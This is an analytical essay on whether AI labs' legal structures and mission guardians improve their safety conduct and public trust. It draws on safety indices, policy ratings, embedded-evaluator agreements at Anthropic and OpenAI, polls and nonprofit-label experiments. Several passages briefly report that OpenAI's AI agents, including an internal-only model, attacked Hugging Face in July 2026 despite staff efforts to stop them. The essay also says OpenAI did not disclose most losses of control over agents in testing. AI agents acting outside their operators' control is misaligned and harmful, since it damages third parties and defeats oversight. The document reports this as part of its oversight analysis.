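Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D-. DeepSeek, also Chinese, and the French company Mistral failed.

OpenAI is 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind, which is 0.69 ahead of Meta and 1.36 ahead of xAI. The labs without mission guardians differ from one another much more than Google DeepMind, the best of them, differs from OpenAI.

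Mission structures also count directly toward a company's score on the index, because one governance indicator is whether the company has enforceable commitments to put safety before profit. A lab could score well on that indicator without behaving any differently. Averaging the five letter grades other than governance gives the same ranking, but OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks to about 0.1 points.

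The risk assessment and current harms grades come closest to measuring conduct. Risk assessment covers tests that companies have run, and current harms covers their models' results on safety benchmarks, along with incidents and military use. The safety frameworks grade is for published policies, and the information sharing grade is mostly for what companies disclose and which voluntary codes they have signed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same grade as each other on risk assessment and on current harms. Anthropic did better than either on current harms.

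Even these grades depend heavily on what the companies choose to reveal. The institute acknowledges it cannot verify individual claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. The evidence also ends a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The reviewers' comments on particular decisions are less favourable to mission structures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. All four reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept some limits. The reviewers thought Anthropic's record on regulation was generally positive but found OpenAI and Google DeepMind more hostile to safety laws. Having a nonprofit parent does not seem to have made OpenAI lobby differently from Google.

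OpenAI has a committee outside management that can halt a release, which may matter in a crisis. The institute could not tell whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt one without the executives' agreement, and it found no such power for Meta's board.

### Changes since 2024

*“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post, reports that Anthropic got a C in the first index, in 2024, while the other five companies got a D+ or lower and Meta failed. By December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Progress then stalled, and OpenAI slipped to a C in 2026, though its score of 2.28 was just below 2.3, the value of a C+.

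Google DeepMind has no mission guardians, but its grade rose along with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The grades are only roughly comparable over time because the institute has added companies and indicators.

xAI was fourth and Meta sixth in December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. By summer 2026 Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. The reviewers noticed that Meta had begun to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. A company's conduct can evidently improve when different people run it, even if its legal form stays the same.

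### Ratings of written policies

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, rates only what companies have committed to in their published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how much risk it will accept, how it reduces risk, and who makes and checks the decisions.

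Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Only Anthropic gave a detailed description of an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits.

In an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings in 2025, Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. The scores for Anthropic and Google DeepMind had fallen since the first round in October 2024.

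These ratings show a clearer advantage for the two labs with mission structures than the index does. But Stelling and colleagues warn that a company's documented commitments may not reflect its practice, and they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Companies can also abandon written commitments. Two months after the study came out, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

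The ranking also depends on what the raters look for. Stein-Perlman (2025), a researcher who tracked the labs' actions on the website AI Lab Watch, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 32% and Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information about risks. But on planning for dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind led with 26%, while Anthropic got 14% and OpenAI got zero. These scores are one person's judgment as of July 2025.

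### Whether profit always wins

Lévesque compares the legal forms of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic instead of grading them, and uses their differences and OpenAI's changes over time to ask whether structure affects what the companies do. Lévesque examines the companies' practices, then how outsiders could enforce their missions, and concludes that all three put financial interest first.

Lévesque attributes the result mainly to the expense of training and running AI models, which forces the companies to keep raising funds whatever their charters say. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion.

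This explanation fits much of what OpenAI has done, including removing the caps on investors' profits. It also fits Anthropic's reasons for weakening its pause policy, since a lab that falls behind will find it harder to raise money. But Lévesque's claim that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favour of financial interest is too strong.

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is the clearest counterexample to the view that labs with mission structures always put money first. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, but a company that always put money first would have signed.

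The refusal is weak evidence that Anthropic's structure makes it behave more safely, because public accounts credit Dario Amodei rather than the trust. Anthropic also still did a good deal of military work after the refusal. The index's reviewers criticised a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

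### Why the comparison cannot isolate the effect of structure

Five American labs are too few to show much. If structure made no difference and the ranking were random, OpenAI and Anthropic would take the top two places one time in ten. Adding the Chinese and French companies makes the pattern look stronger, but they differ from the American labs in many ways besides structure. The institute notes, for instance, that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their government regulates them differently.

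Founders also choose their labs' structures, and those who worry about AI risk are more likely to set up a trust, hire safety researchers and publish their test results. Anthropic might therefore have scored just as well with the same founders and an ordinary board.

Google DeepMind's leaders wanted an independent structure and did not get one, so the lab provides a partial check on whether leaders or structure explain the differences between labs. Its scores are close to OpenAI's, which suggests that the people in charge account for much of the difference. But Google DeepMind has a very rich parent and does not have to raise money from outside investors, which might make caution easier for it than for OpenAI. If so, the similar scores could hide a real benefit from OpenAI's structure.

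The labs also influence one another. They compete for the same customers and researchers, so a reckless lab puts pressure on all of them. They also copy good practices, as when OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted scaling policies after Anthropic published its first. If Anthropic's structure helped produce that policy, it also made its competitors safer, and comparing the labs would miss that benefit.

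Shareholder pressure differs less between labs with mission structures and conventional companies than their legal forms suggest. Founders hold most of the votes at Google's parent company and at Meta, so outside investors cannot replace the board there either.

Looking inside each lab for decisions that its guardians changed would be more informative. The best public example comes from Zico Kolter, who testified that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. A dozen such cases, with dates and reasons, would be better evidence of whether OpenAI's structure works than its rank in any index.

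### Inspectors inside the labs

Companies do not have to publish most of the information needed to judge such decisions. The tax law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that this makes it "really hard to know how well a company is governed." In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let in embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a lab with continuing access to its systems and staff.

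Outside evaluators used to test models mostly after they were finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is not enough, because a model can do harm while a lab is still using it internally, and because much of the risk depends on the lab's own procedures, such as how staff respond to an alert. Tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack.

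Anthropic promised embedded assessors in September. Its first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic would be paying the firm that evaluates it. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better.

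In October Anthropic went further and gave the nonprofit METR what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

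Altman had also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than he promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. The table compares three of the agreements. The details of Apollo's come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

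| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | One report, with nothing about internal-only models |
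| What the lab can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Any non-public information |

All three groups can tell the public how redactions affected their work. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

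The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap, because such a model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar danger, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

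Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Goodfire's role seems particularly far from independent inspection, since Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers find problems during training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work.

### An early report from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reports findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a broader right than the one it announced in October. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could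 and could not discuss.

This result is mixed. Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning, so they have to trust its judgment. But Anthropic let METR publish the report only two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and the report prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR. Allowing publication may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks, since investors also like to hear about faster research.

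METR's independence matters more when readers cannot see the evidence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a building that also hosts some lab staff.

Gyges, writing before Anthropic published the terms, adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's role whenever it likes. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. OpenAI's pilots expire, and although Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, they have not settled the details. A law like the one Amodei has proposed would take the decision to continue outside scrutiny away from the labs.

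If Anthropic ended METR's inspection early after a critical report, outsiders would at least see it and conclude that the criticism was the reason, whereas a board can stop asking hard questions without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Inspection and promises as grounds for belief

A lab's governance structure gives people a reason to expect good decisions, because it puts certain people in charge and limits what investors can do to them. An inspection can provide evidence of what the lab has already done, such as whether staff ignored an alert, which nobody could learn from the lab's charter.

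Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 90% of careful labs and 80% of careless ones would adopt a mission structure, learning that a lab has one raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to only about 53%. If inspectors would clear 90% of careful labs but only 30% of careless ones, a clean report raises the chance from 50% to 75%. But if the lab can steer inspectors away from its worst problems, so that 70% of careless labs pass, a clean report raises it to only about 56%. The value of a clean report as evidence therefore depends heavily on the terms of the inspectors' access.

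Inspection also works for any kind of company. Google or Meta could invite an inspection by METR without changing who elects its board, and the public would learn more from the inspection than from another mission statement.

Inspectors have no power to stop anything themselves, so they need to report to someone who does, and a mission structure can help provide that. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and can take concerns to it directly, which gives the committee a source of information other than OpenAI's own staff. Anthropic's trustees could probably also get METR's unredacted findings by using their right to request information.

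## What surveys and experiments show about public trust

Few people will read an inspector's report or a trust agreement, so most judge AI companies on much less information. Surveys in 2025 and 2026 found that most Americans distrust these companies. No published survey seems to have tested whether a lab's legal form affects public trust. The nearest evidence comes from experiments outside AI, in which researchers described the same organisation to different people and changed only its label.

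### How far Americans trust companies with AI

In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Eight percent had a great deal or quite a bit, 25% had some, and 59% had not too much or none.

Gallup and Bentley University ask a similar question about how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In a web survey of 3,007 US adults in May 2025, 3% trusted businesses a lot, 28% some, 41% not much and 28% not at all, according to Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025). The question covers all businesses, including banks and supermarkets that use chatbots, so the answers are only partly about the labs.

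Quinnipiac University (2026) asks US adults whether businesses are doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. The table shows how answers to these questions and to Pew's question about the government have changed. The 2026 figure for trust in businesses is from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

| Answer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly | 21% | | 31% | 27% |
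| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | | 59% | | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | | 62% | | 67% |
| Businesses are doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI | | | 13% | 12% |

Trust has fallen slightly overall since 2025, but more sharply among young adults. The share of people aged 18 to 29 with at least some trust in businesses fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%.

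OpenAI restructured in October 2025, between Pew's two surveys, and public confidence in companies did not change. This is only weak evidence that the restructuring had no effect on trust, because the question covered all US companies and most people probably never heard about the restructuring.

None of these questions mentions safety, but in an earlier poll, from 2024, David Binder Research asked 800 likely California voters whether they trusted technology companies developing AI to focus adequately on safety. Sixty-six percent did not, 25% did, and the rest were unsure.

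### Companies, governments and independent experts

The largest recent survey is Anthropic's, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). It found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, and independent experts got 43%. Anthropic gained nothing obvious by publishing such a poor result for its industry, though it linked the survey to its proposals for mandatory outside testing.

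Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) ranks companies and government the other way round. AI companies had a net trust score (the share of people who trust an institution minus the share who don't) of −14, higher than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government.

Anthropic asked who should decide how AI develops, whereas Morning Consult asked who would use AI responsibly. Someone could reasonably want the government to set the rules for AI but not to use it. Pew's figures have the same problem, because Pew asked about responsible use by companies but effective regulation by government.

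Trust in government also depends on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. A lab that wants the government to vouch for its safety may therefore reassure one party's supporters while alarming the other's.

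The US public has more confidence in universities than in large technology companies, though this comparison is not specific to AI. Gallup (2026) found in June that 38% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education, 20% in large technology companies and 9% in Congress.

Most US adults want someone to oversee advanced AI. In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle surveyed 2,000 US adults for RAND (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). They asked people to rate, on a ten-point scale, how important it was for "a responsible entity" to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. Forty-eight percent answered ten, and 78% answered six or more.

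Sargent and colleagues then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The most popular answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked a partnership, either between countries or between government and business. Private firms and the US government each got moderate support.

A nonprofit was not among the possible answers, even though the earlier question had given one as an example of a responsible overseer. Including it would have produced the first good figure on whether Americans would rather have a charity than a company in charge of advanced AI.

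Majorities also supported independent testing, along with government regulation, in a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group.

Experts agreed with the public about outside checks well before the labs allowed many of them. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society in April and May of that year to judge 50 statements about what labs should do, and 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with a statement. Support reached 98% for several practices, including outside audits of models and tests for dangerous capabilities before release. Telling other labs about one's plans had the lowest mean score, 0.4 on a scale from −2 to 2.

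Respondents from the labs agreed most strongly, averaging 1.54, against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in universities. Schuett and colleagues chose whom to invite, so the results do not represent all AI experts. Agreeing with a statement in an anonymous survey also doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Anthropic and OpenAI did not let in embedded assessors until autumn 2026, more than three years after nearly everyone in the survey had endorsed outside audits.

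### What people know about individual labs

Many Americans know too little about the labs to trust one more than another. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,187 registered voters, in which 96% said they had heard of Google, 74% of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI. Only 1.8% claimed to know an invented company on the list, so few people were ticking boxes at random.

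About half of voters had not heard of Anthropic, so they could not have had a view on its Long-Term Benefit Trust. More people have probably heard of the company since its stock market listing, but that doesn't mean they know who appoints its board. Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 31% of 2,000 adults were unfamiliar with Altman, even though he has been in the news for years. No representative poll seems to have asked people who controls OpenAI or Anthropic, or what they thought of OpenAI's restructuring.

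Echo Group's *AI Governance Trust Crisis* (2026), a poll conducted during Musk's trial, reports that 45% of its 137 respondents were mainly worried about AI companies putting profit before safety. The sample is small and the answers concern the profit motive in general, so the poll provides almost no evidence of what the public thinks of the restructuring.

Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) listed six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked in an open-ended question whether respondents had strong feelings about any of them. Most could not tell the companies apart. Those with opinions tended to mention ethics, privacy and whether a company put profit before the public good.

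One woman in Ohio had warmed to Anthropic after hearing that it had refused the government's demands. "I don't want an AI maker that will bow down to anybody," she told Slingshot Strategies. This is only one answer, but she was responding to an action that hurt the company, and she didn't mention a trust or a benefit corporation.

Axios (2026) reported in May that Anthropic also ranked 15th by reputation among 100 highly visible brands. This doesn't contradict the finding that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, because people can admire a company's products or its stand against the Pentagon and still not want it to decide how AI develops.

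In the same ranking, politics seems to have affected OpenAI's reputation a good deal. Its score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The change of party in the White House during those two years is a much more likely explanation for the wider gap than OpenAI's change of legal structure in the same period.

Older polls do not suggest that nonprofit control made OpenAI popular. *New Poll*, from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), found in November 2023 that most voters thought Altman's firing and return had increased the need for regulation. In 2024, AIPI found that 52% of Americans had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI, while 54% had a favourable opinion of Microsoft and 61% of Google, both ordinary corporations. However, AIPI favours regulation, and it ran the 2024 poll soon after OpenAI had closed its long-term safety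 team, so the comparison is a poor test of how legal form affects public opinion.

### Experiments with nonprofit labels

An experiment can isolate the effect of a label by keeping everything else the same. In *Nonprofits Are Seen as Warm and For-Profits as Competent*, Aaker, Vohs and Mogilner (2010) showed 127 people at Stanford University a laptop bag made by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Half saw the address mozilla.org at the top of the page and half saw mozilla.com.

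On a seven-point scale, people who saw ".org" rated Mozilla warmer (4.22 against 3.64) but less competent (5.29 against 5.64). The gap in warmth is a little over half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Yet most people who saw ".org" did not conclude that Mozilla was a nonprofit. Their average agreement that it was one was only 2.94 out of seven, and they agreed more strongly that it was a for-profit.

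Aaker and colleagues got similar results when they used the words "nonprofit" and "for-profit" with 123 other people. People were also less willing to buy from a nonprofit because it seemed less competent, but this reluctance disappeared when the researchers added a sign of credibility, such as an endorsement from a respected source.

A later study suggests that a nonprofit label may do little to make an organisation seem warmer. For *The Perceived Difference*, Xu (2019) recruited 1,210 people online and described two invented social enterprises, one in daycare and one in recycling. Some read that the organisation was a nonprofit, some that it was a for-profit, and some read nothing about its status.

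People rated the nonprofit as warmer than the for-profit by 0.46 to 0.48 standard deviations. This means that if one person from each group were picked at random, the one who read about the nonprofit would give the higher rating about 63% of the time. But the nonprofit scored hardly any better than the organisation with no label, and Xu concludes that people penalise for-profits rather than reward nonprofits.

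Half of the participants also saw a four-star rating from 54 users, which did not significantly change the label's effect. This seems to conflict with the finding that an endorsement closed the gap in willingness to buy. It may matter who does the rating, and Xu suggests people might pay more attention to an authorised outside evaluator than to anonymous ratings.

In an experiment described in NextBillion's *Public Favors Nonprofit over For-profit Social Enterprise* (2017), people gave 40% less to an education project when they believed the organisation behind it also made a profit. But people overestimate how profitable companies are, and Lee and Winterich write in *A big hurdle do-good companies face* that a social venture can gain their support by pointing out how little it earns.

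### Experiments with benefit corporation labels

Less familiar legal forms do less to win trust. The closest to OpenAI's old capped-profit company is probably the low-profit limited liability company, or L3C, which may earn money but must put a charitable or educational purpose first. EIX's *Why the L3C Label May Not Help Socially Responsible Companies Sell More* describes a 2015 study in which more than 300 consumers compared an L3C with an ordinary company. The label did not make them more willing to buy or more likely to think that the company had a social mission. Half of them had read a short explanation of the form, which made no difference.

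A company's legal structure may matter more to investors. *Does Benefit Corporation Status Matter to Investors?* (2021) surveyed 136 investors and 57 business students, who expected a benefit corporation to behave more responsibly in future than an ordinary company with the same social responsibility rating. About a third preferred to invest in the benefit corporation when the ordinary company offered higher returns.

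That confidence might be justified if founders who choose the form are more committed. But Delaware law makes the form easy to adopt and makes directors' duties under it hard to enforce, so an investor who had read the statute might well expect less of it.

Some people may confuse a public benefit corporation with a B Corp and assume that an outsider has checked the company. B Corp is a private certification that a company can earn whatever its legal form. In late 2025, 40% of 2,135 people in the United States and Canada had heard of it, according to *20 Years In*, a survey by B Lab, the certifier. The label influences buyers only if they know what it means, according to Smith School of Business' *Does B Corp Certification Motivate Customers?*

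### What carries over to AI labs

The dislike of profit probably carries over to AI labs. If people rate an organisation lower when they learn that it is for-profit, OpenAI and Anthropic have a reason to talk about public benefit, OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust more than about their shareholders. OpenAI's cap might have reassured people who heard only that it limited profits, but less so if they had also heard that the limit was a hundred times the investment.

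The size of the effects is harder to apply to AI labs, because participants knew almost nothing about the organisation except its label, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT every day has much more to judge OpenAI by. People also need an AI lab to be competent as well as warm. OpenAI's staff did not want their agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, but they failed to stop them. If a nonprofit label makes a lab seem kinder and less capable, people could trust its intentions more but its safeguards less.

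The labs' structures are also much more complicated than the labels in these experiments. OpenAI is a charity that controls a company with outside shareholders, and nobody knows whether people would react to the charity or to the shareholders. Schlesinger, Mitchell and Gray (*Restoring Public Legitimacy to the Nonprofit Sector*, 2004) argue that Americans have only a limited understanding even of ordinary nonprofits.

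Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, whether a lab's legal structure affects trust in its safety claims. They could describe the same invented lab to several thousand people, telling some that it was an ordinary corporation, others that it was a public benefit corporation, and the rest that a nonprofit controlled it. They would then ask everyone how much they believed the lab's claim that its new model was safe. Afterwards, they could explain who has the power to remove the lab's overseers and ask again. If the nonprofit's advantage disappeared, the nonprofit label had created trust that the lab's actual structure did not justify.

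### When trust and distrust are justified

The public has good reasons for its low trust, though many distrustful people could not name them. OpenAI did not disclose most of the times it lost control of AI agents in testing, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before the promise had required any sacrifice.

Public distrust does little to improve AI companies' behaviour if it falls equally on all of them. If people cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one, the careful lab wins few customers by delaying a product. The labs' structures and promises may matter more to staff, large customers and legislators, who have more reason to learn how the labs differ, but surveys of the general public do not measure what those groups think.

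High trust can be just as poorly founded. In *The Effects of Organizational Trust on Investors' Expectations and Allocations* (2026), Agnew, Gropper and colleagues asked US workers to divide hypothetical retirement savings among index funds. Two of the four groups could choose unbranded funds or financially identical ones that carried an investment company's name. People put 65% of their savings in the company's funds when it was highly trusted and 42% when it was less trusted. They also expected the less trusted company's funds to return two to three percentage points less, although the name was no guide to performance.

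Among people who understood finance well, the name barely changed what they expected to earn, but they still put more money with the trusted company. Similarly, someone who knows how little a benefit corporation's directors have to do might still feel reassured by the name. The comparison is limited because AI labs, unlike identical index funds, are not interchangeable. A lab's name can tell people something useful if it reminds them of how the lab has behaved.

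Familiarity may also raise trust for reasons that have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's survey, the 2,717 people who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than other respondents did. People who use a chatbot daily learn whether it writes good emails, but not whether the lab that made it protects its model weights or investigates alerts. These heavy users seem partly aware of this, since 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of everyone surveyed.
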